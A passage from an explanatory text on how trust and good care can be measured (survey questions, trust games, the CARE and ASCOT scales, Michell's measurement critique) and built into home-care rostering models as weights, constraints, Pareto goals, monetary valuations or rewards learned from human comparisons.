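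Narrower questions predicted behaviour better. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" passed $2.21 more. However, Glaeser and colleagues found that their two questions about strangers predicted behaviour only between strangers. They also made an index from how often students lent money, lent possessions or left their door unlocked. It had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount passed, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

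An index of three of the general questions did correlate with how much students returned when they were the second player (0.34). Glaeser and colleagues concluded that the standard question may measure trustworthiness rather than trust. However, in *How much should we trust the World Values Survey trust question?*, Johnson and Mislin compared many experiments and found that survey answers were related to the amount passed but not to the amount returned.

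Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, in *Understanding Trust*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They had 502 MBA students in Chicago play both roles with $50 and predict how much their partner would return for each possible amount. The students' survey answers were related to these predictions, at least for large amounts. The amount they passed depended on both their predictions and their preferences, such as their attitude to risk. Students also tended to predict that others would behave as they did, so a trustworthy person would often expect trustworthiness and give the trusting answer. On this explanation, the survey question mostly measures the belief that Baier describes, while the amount passed in the game also reflects other motives. Sapienza and colleagues recommend using the predicted return on large amounts as the measure of trust.

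The link is also weak because both measures are unstable. *Measures of Interpersonal Trust* (Carlin, Love and Smith, 2017) looked at people in Spain and Colombia who answered the standard question twice, seven months apart. The correlation between the two answers averaged 0.44. This estimates the question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from chance. Some people's trust may really have changed in those months, in which case the question is more reliable than this. Behaviour in the game was about as unstable.

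Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with other measures. Among 2,375 people in seven countries, the correlation between survey answers and the money people passed in the game was 0.11. The survey answers had a reliability of 0.44, and the standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of that number, which gives the 0.17 that Carlin and colleagues report. Also correcting for error in the game raises it to about 0.25. Even without random error, the two measures would have little in common.

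People's answers to questions about trust match their behaviour in the game somewhat better when they know whom they are being asked to trust. In one round of the Spanish study, both the question and the game named the other person's region or political party. The correlation averaged 0.40, compared with 0.05 when the other person was anonymous. A home-care agency should probably ask clients about a particular carer rather than about carers or people in general.

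Researchers also judge a measure by what it predicts. Across the studies that Carlin and colleagues collected, survey answers accounted for 18% of the variation in the logarithm of national income per head, and game results for 8%. Without the experiments on students, survey answers accounted for 20% and game results for 26%. These results don't settle which measure is better, and a measure of something other than trust could also predict income.

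Survey answers are comparable between groups only if the question means the same thing to each group. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel showed in 2011 that "most people" covers a much narrower circle in some countries than in others, so the same answer can express different amounts of trust in strangers. Groups within a country may also use a scale from 0 to 10 differently. This could explain some of the gap in the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), which reports lower trust in government among women, younger adults and people with little formal education.

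### Two scales for care

Doctors' patients can rate the care they receive using the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure, which Mercer, Maxwell and colleagues introduced in *The consultation and relational empathy (CARE) measure* (2004). After a consultation, the patient rates how good the practitioner was at ten things:

- making them feel at ease
- letting them tell their story
- really listening
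- being interested in them as a whole person
- fully understanding their concerns
- showing care and compassion
- being positive
- explaining things clearly
- helping them to take control
- making a plan of action with them

The response options run from "poor" (1) to "excellent" (5), according to EMERGE, a catalogue of research scales, so the total for the ten items is between 10 and 50. If a patient leaves out one or two items or marks them as not applicable, the scorer replaces them with the average of the rest. If more than two are missing, the scorer discards the questionnaire. Several items cover attentiveness in Tronto's sense, which visit records miss, but none covers what happens to the patient afterwards.

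*Relevance and practical use of the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure* (Mercer, McConnachie and colleagues, 2005) tested the scale in ordinary use with 3,044 patients of 26 family doctors in the west of Scotland. Only 3.1% thought that more than two items didn't apply to them. Average scores didn't depend on patients' gender, emotional distress or the deprivation of the area. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the scale works equally well for everyone. If patients in poor areas received less empathy and also expected less, their scores could match those of patients in rich areas. *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) later studied the scale's validity and reliability for nurses, whose work is closer to home care.

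The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), which Ann Netten and colleagues developed at the University of Kent, is about the client's life instead. It covers eight areas: control over daily life, personal cleanliness, food and drink, safety, social contact, how people spend their time, the state of their home, and dignity. For each area, the client picks one of four statements. For control, the statements range from having as much control as they want to having none. Only the dignity question is directly about how carers treat the client. Its statements describe how the way the client is helped makes them feel about themselves.

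Netten's team asked members of the public to choose between the situations that the statements describe, and calculated weights from their choices, so the steps between statements didn't have to be equal. A score of 1 means the best situation in every area, and 0 means a state that people thought no better than being dead. The worst possible score is −0.17. Going from as much control as one wants to adequate control lowers the score by about 0.02. The next step down, to some control but not enough, lowers it by about 0.08, and losing all control lowers it by a further 0.11.

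To test ASCOT's validity, Juliette Malley and colleagues interviewed 301 older people who used home care in England. They predicted which facts about a person's health, home and services each ASCOT answer would be related to, and found the expected relationships for most items. This evidence supports using ASCOT to study whether services improve people's lives. It doesn't show that ASCOT measures trust, because a client could have clean clothes, good meals and plenty of company and still be afraid of her carer.

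### The error in a score

Suppose a home-care agency adapts the CARE Measure for its own clients, and the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and a reliability of 0.84. (These figures are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy.) The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between someone's score and the average they would give if they could answer many times without remembering:

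8 × √(1 − 0.84) = 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 points

If a client gives her carer a score of 42, the 95% interval is about 6.3 points either way, or roughly 36 to 48. The agency can't tell from one questionnaire whether she thinks her carer is good or outstanding.

Averaging across clients reduces the error. Mercer, McConnachie and colleagues found that 50 patients were enough for a reliable average for one doctor. With 50 clients and the same standard deviation, the standard error of a carer's average is 8 ÷ √50, or 1.1 points. But few home carers have 50 clients. With ten, the standard error is 2.5 points, and two carers' averages would have to differ by about 7 points for the agency to be reasonably confident that the difference is real. An optimisation model given averages of 42 and 40 will treat the first carer as better unless the modeller accounts for the error.

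### Michell's objection

Researchers who report averages and standard errors assume that one point stands for the same amount everywhere on the scale. Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that psychologists routinely make such assumptions and seldom test them. He divides measurement into two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether the attribute is a quantity, with differences that add up as lengths do. The instrumental task is to build a procedure that estimates how much of it there is. Psychologists work hard on the instrumental task but, in Michell's view, mostly skip the scientific one. He blames this partly on Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numbers by a rule, because any questionnaire with a scoring rule meets that definition.

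High reliability and good predictions don't answer Michell's objection, because a measure of an attribute that can only be ranked could have both. Clients could rank their carers by trust in the same order every month, and the ranking could predict who asks for a replacement, even if it made no sense to ask whether one gap in trust was twice another.

The scientific task isn't hopeless, however. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to look for quantitative structure in an attribute that nobody can lay end to end like rods. Their method, conjoint measurement, uses only judgements of order. Suppose trust depends on how long a client has known her carer and on how punctual the carer is, and that the two contributions simply add up. Now suppose that a client makes these judgements:

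1. She trusts a carer she has known for six months who is often late at least as much as one she has known for one month who is sometimes late.
2. She trusts a carer she has known for a year who is sometimes late at least as much as one she has known for six months who is never late.

She must then trust a carer she has known for a year, who is often late, at least as much as one she has known for a month, who is never late. This follows because each judgement can be written as an inequality between sums. When the two are added together, the contributions of "six months" and "sometimes late" appear on both sides and cancel out, leaving the third comparison. If clients often make the first two judgements and reject the third, the contributions don't add up in this way. Trust could still be a quantity, since acquaintance and punctuality might combine differently. This is a real test, but a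 full one needs many more combinations, and clients who can answer consistently.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in 2004 that psychologists do test the assumption when they fit statistical models to answers. In the Rasch model, for example, the chance that a client says yes to an item depends on the difference between her trust and the item's difficulty. Letting a carer in might be an easy item, giving the carer a key a harder one, and handing over a bank card harder still. If the answers fit the model, that is some evidence that trust is a quantity, as the model assumes.

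Michell finds it puzzling that researchers would learn less about the quantity if people answered more carefully. If people answered without any randomness, each client would say yes to every item up to her level of trust and no to the rest, and the answers would show only an order. All the information about distances comes from how often people depart from that pattern. Defenders can say that the randomness is part of how trust works, not a mistake. But checking the model's fit tests several assumptions together, and Michell is right that a good fit isn't specific evidence that trust is a quantity.

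### What an order allows

Another reply is to give up the claim to a quantity and use the order. An ordinal scale, like the trust ranking of rosters A, B and C, conveys only order. It therefore forbids conclusions that depend on the choice of numbers, and most comparisons of averages do. Suppose three clients each rate two carers on one item:

| Carer | Ratings | Average if "excellent" is 5 | Average if "excellent" is 8 |
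| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | good, good, very good | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| E | fair, fair, excellent | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The order of the words doesn't determine whether "excellent" should count as 5 or 8, yet that choice decides which carer has the higher average. Adding up ten items has the same problem, because it assumes that a one-step gain on "explaining things clearly" makes up for a one-step loss on "showing care and compassion".

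The agency can still compare medians, which are "good" for D and "fair" for E however it numbers the words. It can also report the share of clients who gave at least a certain rating, as the OECD reports the share answering 6 or more. Comparing averages is safe if one carer has at least as large a share as another at every cut-off and a larger share at one of them, because her average is then higher under every numbering that keeps the order. D and E don't meet this condition, because all of D's clients rated her at least "good", against a third of E's, but only E has an "excellent". The ratings alone don't determine which carer is better overall.

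Combining ratings from different clients assumes that one client's "good" means the same as another's. If each client ranks carers accurately but uses the words in her own way, even medians across clients would be unreliable. An agency can partly avoid this problem by comparing each client's answers with her own earlier ones, or by asking a more definite question, such as whether she would give the carer a key.

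A measure can also be good enough for one purpose without being a general measure of the value. If the agency wants to find clients who are afraid of their carers, it needs a question that frightened clients answer differently from others, but it doesn't need to know how much more frightened one client is than another. Michell could still be right that the number doesn't measure a quantity, so the agency is responsible for not using it as one.

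### Which uses the evidence supports

Repeated surveys can track trust in a government over several years if the wording and the way of finding respondents stay the same. The evidence is weaker for ranking countries by general trust. Carlin and colleagues compared averages for 36 countries and found a correlation of only 0.29 between survey answers and game results. The standard question is close to useless for predicting what one person will do, though questions about particular people or past behaviour are somewhat better. None of these instruments separates trust from reliance by itself. An agency that wants to know about goodwill has to ask the client whether she thinks her carer cares what happens to her, and the answer will measure only the client's belief.

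The parts of care that clients experience are easier to assess. The CARE Measure, a questionnaire, can give feedback on how a practitioner treats people if enough of them respond. Another questionnaire, ASCOT, can help show whether a service gives people more control, company and comfort. People with severe dementia may be unable to fill in either one, so ASCOT has a version for care homes that combines observation with interviews of residents, staff and relatives. An observer can more easily tell whether a resident is clean and occupied than whether she feels safe with the person washing her.

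A roster model needs more than clients' answers, because it must score rosters that nobody has worked yet. The agency would have to estimate from earlier rosters how those answers change when clients see fewer carers or get a different one, and the error in that estimate would add to the error in the answers. For roster C, the agency could skip the estimate, because the woman who fears her carer already knows which assignment is wrong for her. Asking her a single question without the carer present would be enough to rule that assignment out.

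## Entering the value as a weight, a limit or a separate goal

An agency with a score for trust, or for something close to it, can use the score in three main ways. It can add the score to the objective with a weight, require a minimum score as a constraint, or keep the score as a separate goal and ask a person to choose among the best rosters.

Suppose an agency has three new rosters to choose from. Its managers score each roster from 0 to 10 for continuity of carer, giving higher scores when clients see more familiar carers. The rosters with higher scores include fewer visits, because carers travel further to reach clients they already know.

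| Roster | Visits | Continuity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 2 |
| B | 170 | 5 |
| C | 120 | 8 |

### A weighted term

The agency could pick a weight w, which is the number of visits it would give up for one more point of continuity, and maximise visits + w × continuity. The totals are 200 + 2w for A, 170 + 5w for B and 120 + 8w for C. A scores highest if w is below 10, B if w is between 10 and about 16.7, and C if w is higher.

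With a weight, every improvement in continuity improves a roster's score, and the model returns a roster even when all the options are bad. The agency also has to write down its exchange rate, so carers and clients can challenge it. But people find weights hard to choose. Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that weights are difficult to interpret even for people willing to give them, partly because their effects depend on scales and units. If the agency rescored continuity from 0 to 100, it would need a weight a tenth as large to express the same preference.

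A weighted sum also lets gains in one thing offset losses in another, sometimes more than anyone intended. *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (Kieu, Do and To, 2026) examines an existing model that adds up how well carers suit the services they provide, then subtracts penalties for overtime and for each extra carer who shares a client's repeated visits. The paper compares this model with a program that follows a strict order of priority. The program first finds the smallest possible number of extra carers and fixes that number as a constraint. It then minimises overtime and fixes that too, before looking for the most suitable carers.

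On 48 artificial test cases, the strict order reduced the number of extra carers in 43 and overtime in 47. The median reduction was 5.5 extra carers. Suitability fell in every case, by a median of 6.3%. The strict order is not obviously better for clients, who also benefit from a suitable carer.

Kieu and colleagues then tried larger penalties. Multiplying both by eight gave the same results as the strict order in 25 of the 48 cases, and none of the weights they tried did so in all of them. Much larger weights would have worked because these quantities, like those in the score 1000 × care + profit, are whole numbers with upper limits.

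### A constraint

The agency could instead maximise visits among the rosters with a continuity score of at least 4. This rules out A and selects B. As with trust, a constraint requires only the order of the scores. A constraint also suits a promise to clients, or the view that some things should not be traded for others.

The limit still implies an extreme view about trade-offs. It treats no number of extra visits as enough to make up for a continuity score below 4, and any improvement above 4 as worth nothing. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) observes that solutions therefore tend to "bump up against" constraints. A developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats, for example, will often include the minimum number. If the agency had a fourth roster with 175 visits and a continuity score of 4, the limit would force it to choose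 that roster over B. It would gain five visits and lose a whole point of continuity, which is a bad exchange for anyone who values a point of continuity at more than five visits.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. No roster here has a continuity score of 9, so a model with that limit returns no roster. Modellers can avoid this by letting the agency turn patients away, as Bauerhenne and colleagues do when no single carer can make all of a patient's visits. They also forbid overtime and late visits, even when journeys and visits take the longest times the model allows for. These rules protect the agency's carers and the patients it accepts, but stricter rules can reduce the number of patients it accepts.

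Some modellers vary the limit with the service. *A biobjective Home Care Scheduling Problem with dynamic breaks* (Méndez-Fernández, Lorenzo-Freire and González-Rueda, 2024) describes a model that allows only one carer per client for health services, but treats a maximum of two a week as desirable for social services such as cleaning. This seems sensible if trust matters more for dressing a wound than for vacuuming.

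### Separate goals

An agency that doesn't want to set a weight or a limit in advance can keep visits and continuity as separate goals and look for the Pareto optimal rosters. A roster is Pareto optimal if no other available roster is better for one goal without being worse for another. A, B and C all meet this condition. A roster with 160 visits and a continuity score of 4 would not, because B is better for both goals.

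Méndez-Fernández and colleagues used this approach for a home-care company in northern Spain. An earlier model that Méndez-Fernández worked on for the company put clients' welfare strictly ahead of cost. The newer model treats the two as separate goals and gives the company a set of schedules to choose from. But the welfare goal itself combines how well carers and clients suit each other, on a scale from 0 to 5, with whether visits come at the times clients prefer. Someone had to decide how much each should count before the company saw any schedules.

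Keeping goals separate can reveal rosters that no weight would select. Suppose B provides 150 visits instead of 170. It is still Pareto optimal, because A has worse continuity and C has fewer visits. But B now beats A only if w is above 16.7, and beats C only if w is below 10. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted model would never select B. Requiring a continuity of at least 4 would still select it.

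*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a general condition, convexity, under which each Pareto optimal state is selected by some set of weights. Roughly, for any average of two possible results, some available state must do at least as well. The rosters here don't meet this condition. The average of A and C is 160 visits and a continuity score of 5, which is better than the new B, and no available roster matches it.

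If the agency used rosters A and C in alternate weeks, it would average 160 visits a week, with 200 one week and 120 the next. It probably wouldn't get the average of their continuity, because switching rosters every week would itself replace familiar carers with unfamiliar ones.

Whether a weight can select B also depends on how the managers numbered the continuity scale. Suppose they had given B a 7 instead of a 5, and left A at 2 and C at 8. The rosters would keep the same order, but B would win for any weight between 10 and 30. All three rosters are Pareto optimal with either score for B.

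Other formulas can find B even with its original continuity score. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* describes one of them. According to *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), the weighted Chebyshev method can reach every Pareto optimal state without convexity. In the example, it works like this:

1. Take the best available value for each goal, which is 200 visits and a continuity score of 8.
2. Work out how far each roster falls short on each goal. If one point of continuity counts as 10 visits, A falls short by 0 and 60, B by 50 and 30, and C by 80 and 0.
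3. Choose the roster whose larger shortfall is smallest. This is B, with 50.

The method can also return states that are not Pareto optimal. A roster with 150 visits and a continuity score of 4 would tie with B because its larger shortfall is also 50, although B is plainly better. The modeller needs an extra rule to break such ties.

### Asking people what they would pay

An agency's managers could guess a weight, or infer it from people's choices between rosters. Economists often estimate a value in money instead. In contingent valuation, they ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price.

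The economist Richard Carson, who has designed many of these surveys, explains how a good one works in *Contingent Valuation* (2012). Interviewers describe a problem and a plan that the government is considering. They explain that everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead, usually through a tax or a utility bill, and that the answers may influence the decision. They then ask each person whether they would support the plan at a particular cost, which varies at random between people. Researchers use the share who say yes at each cost to estimate how much people are willing to pay.

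The best-known survey of this kind followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Carson and colleagues estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to prevent a similar spill. Another estimate put the direct losses from cancelled recreation at $4 million, so almost all of the $3 billion came from people who cared about the place without using it.

For example, suppose the home-care agency's clients would together pay $360 a week for one more point of continuity, and the agency values a visit at $30 (both figures are invented). The weight is then 360 ÷ 30 = 12, and with that weight the model selects the original roster B.

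That result is sensitive to errors in the survey. People may offer more when they don't expect to pay. Carson cites a review of experiments in which the median study found that hypothetical offers were 1.35 times real payments. If the clients exaggerated this much, the weight would be about 8.9, and the agency should choose A. Carson thinks these experiments have little relevance to well-designed surveys, which emphasise that the answers may have consequences. In 616 comparisons from 83 studies, estimates from contingent valuation averaged 0.89 times those from people's behaviour, such as how far they travelled to go fishing. Adjusting for that difference would raise the weight to about 13.5, and the agency should still choose B. However, such comparisons are impossible for much of what people care about, because their behaviour doesn't reveal how much they value it.

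The weight also depends on how the question is worded, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If the clients would want $600 a week to accept one point less of continuity, the weight is 20 and the agency should choose C. Choosing between the two questions involves a moral judgement about what clients are already entitled to. If they have a right to a familiar carer, the agency should ask how much compensation they would need to give that up, and otherwise how much they would pay to get it.

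The economist Jerry Hausman thinks such surveys should have no weight in public decisions. In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), he names two long-standing problems, exaggeration and the gap between what people say they would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up. A third problem, which he considers harder to solve, is that answers often don't reflect how much of a good is on offer. He suspects that people invent their answers on the spot.

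Hausman proposes an adding-up test. One group prices a first good, another prices a second good after being told that the first is already secured, and a third prices both together. The two separate prices should add up to the combined price, but Hausman expects their sum to be much higher. An agency could run this test using a familiar carer on weekdays as the first good and a familiar carer at weekends as the second.

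Carson answers that students failed a similar test with coffee and pizza, so the problem is not specific to surveys about public goods. It still matters to a modeller, because if the price people put on continuity depends on which part of it they consider first, the agency has no single weight to use.

Carson has a better reply on the size of the good. A much-cited survey found that people would pay the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. But the respondents had also learned that these were all small shares of the population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". When another economist repeated the survey with shares of 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more for the larger one. Carson also found 30 earlier studies in which people offered more for a larger good.

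Carson had been a principal investigator for the government's damage assessment in the *Exxon Valdez* dispute, and Hausman had edited a volume of critical research that Exxon sponsored. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) later replied to Hausman's criticisms, but claimed only that the debate was still open.

Hausman would rather have no number than one from these surveys, and would leave the decision to the political process. Carson points out that analysts who don't quantify a good still value it implicitly. A regulation that bans any harm to the good implies that its value is unlimited, and an analysis that omits the good implies that its value is zero. A roster model with a strict constraint on continuity resembles the ban, and one that maximises only visits resembles the omission. But Carson's argument applies less well to an agency that treats continuity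 as a separate goal, because a manager can then consider it without putting a price on it.

Some people refuse to name a price. A client may say that a familiar carer is part of decent care, and that she shouldn't have to bid for it. Survey researchers usually call this a protest response, and it is awkward to record. Suppose seven of ten clients would pay $30 a month for a familiar carer and three refuse to answer in money. If the agency counts the refusals as zero, the average is $21, but this treats the people who object most strongly to trading continuity as if they didn't value it. If it leaves them out, the average is $30, which assumes that they would have answered like the others. An agency that takes their objection seriously has a reason to use a constraint, at least for those clients.

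### Valuing trust through life satisfaction

Economists can also estimate the money value of something, such as trust, without asking anyone to name a figure. They ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and separately about their income and circumstances. They then calculate what change in income is associated with the same difference in satisfaction as a given change in trust.

Helliwell and Huang (2008), in *Well-being and Trust in the Workplace*, did this for trust in managers, using a survey of Canadian employees from 2002–03. About 2,500 people rated their life satisfaction, and the trustworthiness of managers at their workplace, from 1 to 10. In simplified form, the model is:

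life satisfaction = δ × log(income) + μ × trust + other factors

The other factors include health, age, marriage, education and contact with friends. The income equivalent of one unit of trust is μ ÷ δ, as a difference in log income. Helliwell and Huang estimated δ at 0.199, and μ at 0.185 for a difference of one standard deviation in trust. A third of a standard deviation, or about 0.7 points on the ten-point scale, is equivalent to a difference of 0.185 ÷ 3 ÷ 0.199 = 0.31 in log income. This is a rise of about 36% in income, although they describe it as a 31% change. By the same calculation, a full standard deviation of trust would be equivalent to multiplying income by two and a half.

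These values are very large, as Helliwell and Huang noticed. In an earlier version, *How's the Job?* (2005), they suggested that managers and workers were missing opportunities to improve workplaces. But the method divides by the estimated effect of income, so it can also produce large values when that estimate is too small. In a second Canadian survey, trust in co-workers had almost the same coefficient as trust in managers had in the first (0.179), but the coefficient for household income was only 0.099, so the implied value of trust was nearly twice as high.

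Cheerful people might also give higher ratings to both their managers and their lives. Helliwell and Huang reply that specific kinds of trust are more strongly related to satisfaction than general trust, which they wouldn't expect if optimism explained everything. Their finding reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, since someone having a bad year may be unhappy with both their job and their life.

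Their model treats the answers about life satisfaction as ordered categories, so it doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal. It does assume that each extra point of trust has the same effect. It also makes the value of trust a fixed share of income, so trust is worth twice as many dollars to someone who earns twice as much. An agency that used these dollar values as weights would give more weight to the trust of its richer clients.

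The values were also about twice as high for women as for men, and twice as high for non-union workers as for union members. Helliwell and Huang suggest that people less bothered by low trust may be more likely to take union jobs, and that unions may protect their members from some of the risks of working for managers they distrust. If so, the value of trust depends partly on what happens when trust is missing. A client who can easily replace her carer may need to trust the carer less than a client who can't.

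Respondents don't have to put a price on trust, so none of them refuse to. But the researchers still calculate a price on behalf of people who would have refused. These estimates are about employees and their managers, so they don't give an agency a weight for clients' trust in carers.

### Judgements in the rest of the model

Weights are the most visible value judgements in a model, but Laufer and colleagues find value judgements in every part of it. Choosing the decision variables means deciding what is open to change. In the roster model, the agency decides which carer visits which client, but the number of carers is fixed. With one more carer, the agency might manage 200 visits with a continuity score of 5, so the conflict between visits and continuity depends partly on a staffing decision that the model leaves out. Laufer and colleagues add that staff-planning models often assume that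 the employer may allocate workers' time freely, which is a view about who should be in control.

Modellers must also decide which value to maximise and which to treat as a limit, because any resources left after meeting the limit go towards the maximised value. Laufer and colleagues compare a private bus company, which maximises profit while providing an agreed level of access to poor areas, with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both models include money and access, but they can lead to very different services. The choice also changes the result for the original rosters, where maximising visits with a continuity score of at least 4 selects B, while maximising continuity with at least 110 visits selects C.

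Some values make poor objectives on their own. Laufer and colleagues point out that if a car company cared only about safety, its cars would stay parked. A care agency that maximised only continuity could get a perfect score by sending one carer to one client and turning everyone else away. Continuity matters because people need care, so an objective that includes it also needs a term or limit for the amount of care.

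Modellers can also leave a value out, through carelessness or on purpose. Laufer and colleagues note that the equations look the same either way, so finding out who is responsible requires evidence from outside the model.

In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum treat the resulting harms as externalities, the economists' term for harms and benefits to people outside a decision. They imagine a company that gives each employee a time slot for using the water cooler, to reduce waiting. The model works as intended, but its objective leaves out the employees' wish for company. Employees no longer meet by chance, so they share fewer ideas and trust each other less, and some may leave.

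The proposed remedy is to include the harm in the model. For each pair of employees, the company estimates the benefit if they share a slot and the harm if they don't, and adds these to the objective. With 50 employees, it needs estimates for 1,225 pairs. In a second example, about software that selects job candidates, the remedy is a constraint that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A value added to the model late must still be expressed as a weight or a limit, which raises the same difficulties.

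The water-cooler remedy also changes what the company values. Nokhiz and colleagues want to identify the interactions that contribute to productivity, so conversations between two friends who never discuss work would add little to the objective. This may be enough for a company that wants its staff to collaborate, but it doesn't represent what the employees lost, since they wanted companionship whether or not it made them productive.

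### Who makes the final choice

A Pareto set usually doesn't settle which state to choose. Finding the set requires only the order of the states on each goal, which doesn't show how much one goal matters compared with another. The set can therefore include extreme options. For example, a roster with one visit and a continuity score of 10 would be Pareto optimal if no other roster scored as high on continuity.

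Adding goals generally makes the Pareto optimal set larger. If 1,000 rosters had random, independent scores on each goal, about 7.5 would be Pareto optimal on average with two goals, and about 29 with three. Real goals are seldom independent, but Ceyhan notes that the set is often too large to inspect. In interactive methods, a person therefore looks at a few options and asks for changes, such as better continuity without losing many visits. Ceyhan's system uses a language model to turn such requests into settings for an optimisation program. The system sometimes misinterpreted what users wanted, so Ceyhan recommends showing them the settings and letting them make corrections.

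The final choice is arguably moral, not computational. Carissimo and Korecki make a related point when they warn against deriving what ought to be from a model of what is. Laufer and colleagues add that calling a decision "optimal" does not justify it morally, because any decision is optimal under a suitable objective and set of options. For example, replacing "maximise" with "minimise" makes the worst decision the optimal one.

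Taken literally, though, the claim is wrong about when the moral choice happens. If a town council votes that a point of continuity is worth 12 visits, it has already made the moral judgement, and choosing B from the original rosters takes only arithmetic. A more accurate claim is that someone has to make such a judgement at some stage, because the visit numbers and continuity scores don't determine a weight, a limit or a favourite among the Pareto optimal rosters.

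Calculation can still improve the judgement. A manager may think that a continuity score of 4 is the least that clients deserve, then reconsider after learning that it would mean 50 fewer visits. With the original B, it would mean only 30 fewer. A reasonable minimum is hard to set without knowing what the agency would have to give up, which a Pareto set shows.

Even discarding the rosters that are not Pareto optimal depends on a moral judgement, because it is safe only if the goals include everything that matters. Suppose a roster has 165 visits and a continuity score of 5. The original B has five more visits and the same continuity score, so a program would discard the 165-visit roster before anyone saw it. But the discarded roster may be better if B pairs a woman with a carer she fears and the discarded roster doesn't. A manager who sees only the Pareto set would be unable to choose it.

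Someone who picks from a set of solutions each week can respond to facts that the model lacks, but can also favour a friend or give in to whoever complained last. A weight or limit set in advance makes such favouritism harder, and clients can challenge it before it affects them. An agency that prefers weekly choices could record what it gives up each time. If it chooses B over A one week, it gives up 10 visits for each point of continuity gained. If it refuses to give up even five the next week, its managers should be able to explain what changed.

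## Learning the value from people's judgements

People often recognise good care when they see it, even if they can't define it. A woman who watches two carers help her mother with lunch may know at once which is better at it. If enough people make such judgements, a program might learn to predict them, and the agency could use its predictions as scores without first defining good care.

AI developers use this approach because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Designers who write a reward by hand must first choose a proxy. For example, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) turns the objective "minimize passenger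 discomfort" into a passenger satisfaction score. Learning from judgements is meant to avoid that choice, although *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a reward inferred from people's choices as a proxy for a true reward that is too complex to write down.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose the agency describes pairs of visits to a panel of clients and relatives, and asks which visit shows better care. The standard model assumes that each visit has a score and that people usually, but not always, choose the visit with the higher score. In the version that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × score), where β measures how consistently people choose the better option. For two visits, with β = 1, this becomes a logistic function of the difference in their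 scores:

chance that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 75% of the panel prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's score is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. If 75% also prefer B to a third visit C, then A's score is about 2.20 higher than C's, and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C, which the agency can check. As in the Rasch model, all the information about the distances between scores comes from how often people's answers differ.

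The scores don't show why the answers differ. Suppose half the panel firmly believe that a good carer does as much as possible for a client, and the other half are just as sure that she should let the client do things for herself. If A is the first kind of visit and B the second, 50% prefer A and the difference in scores is 0. The difference would also be 0 if everyone thought the visits equally good and chose by tossing a coin. But if people hold firm views, the agency could please nearly everyone by giving each client the kind of carer she wants.

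Asking the same people again would help identify those who answered at random, because they would often change their answers. In 2024, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score, so that disagreement appears as a wide spread.

People's choices also don't show whether they choose well. With β = 1 and A ahead by 1.10, the model predicts that 75% will choose A. It predicts the same with β = −1 and A behind by 1.10. The comparisons therefore can't rule out that people tend to choose what is worse by their own standards, though hardly anyone believes this. Systematic errors are a more realistic worry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities. If the panel regularly mistakes a cheerful manner for attentiveness, collecting more comparisons will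 make the estimate more precise but won't remove the error.

### What a single reward can't express

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns to maximise the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the standard set-up, the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One such task requires a robot on a grid to choose any direction and then keep moving that way.

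Continuity of carer has the same structure. Suppose a program chooses either Ann or Beth for a client's morning visit, and either of them for the evening visit. The client doesn't mind who comes as long as it is the same person both times. The reward for the morning visit is *a* if Ann goes and *b* if Beth goes, and the reward for the evening visit is *c* for Ann and *d* for Beth.

| Morning | Evening | Total reward | Acceptable to the client |
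| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Ann | a + c | yes |
| Beth | Beth | b + d | yes |
| Ann | Beth | a + d | no |
| Beth | Ann | b + c | no |

The two acceptable plans have a combined reward of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, both acceptable plans cannot have a higher reward than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

The designer can solve this by including the morning's carer in the description of the evening's situation, and rewarding the program when the evening's carer is the same. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because such rewards are hard to learn. With five carers, there are more than six billion possible sequences of 14 visits. A program that rewards continuity needs to store only the previous carer, but it is much less clear what it would need to store to reward trust, since a harsh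 word from months ago might still matter. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the result as a limit on one way of writing goals, which seems right.

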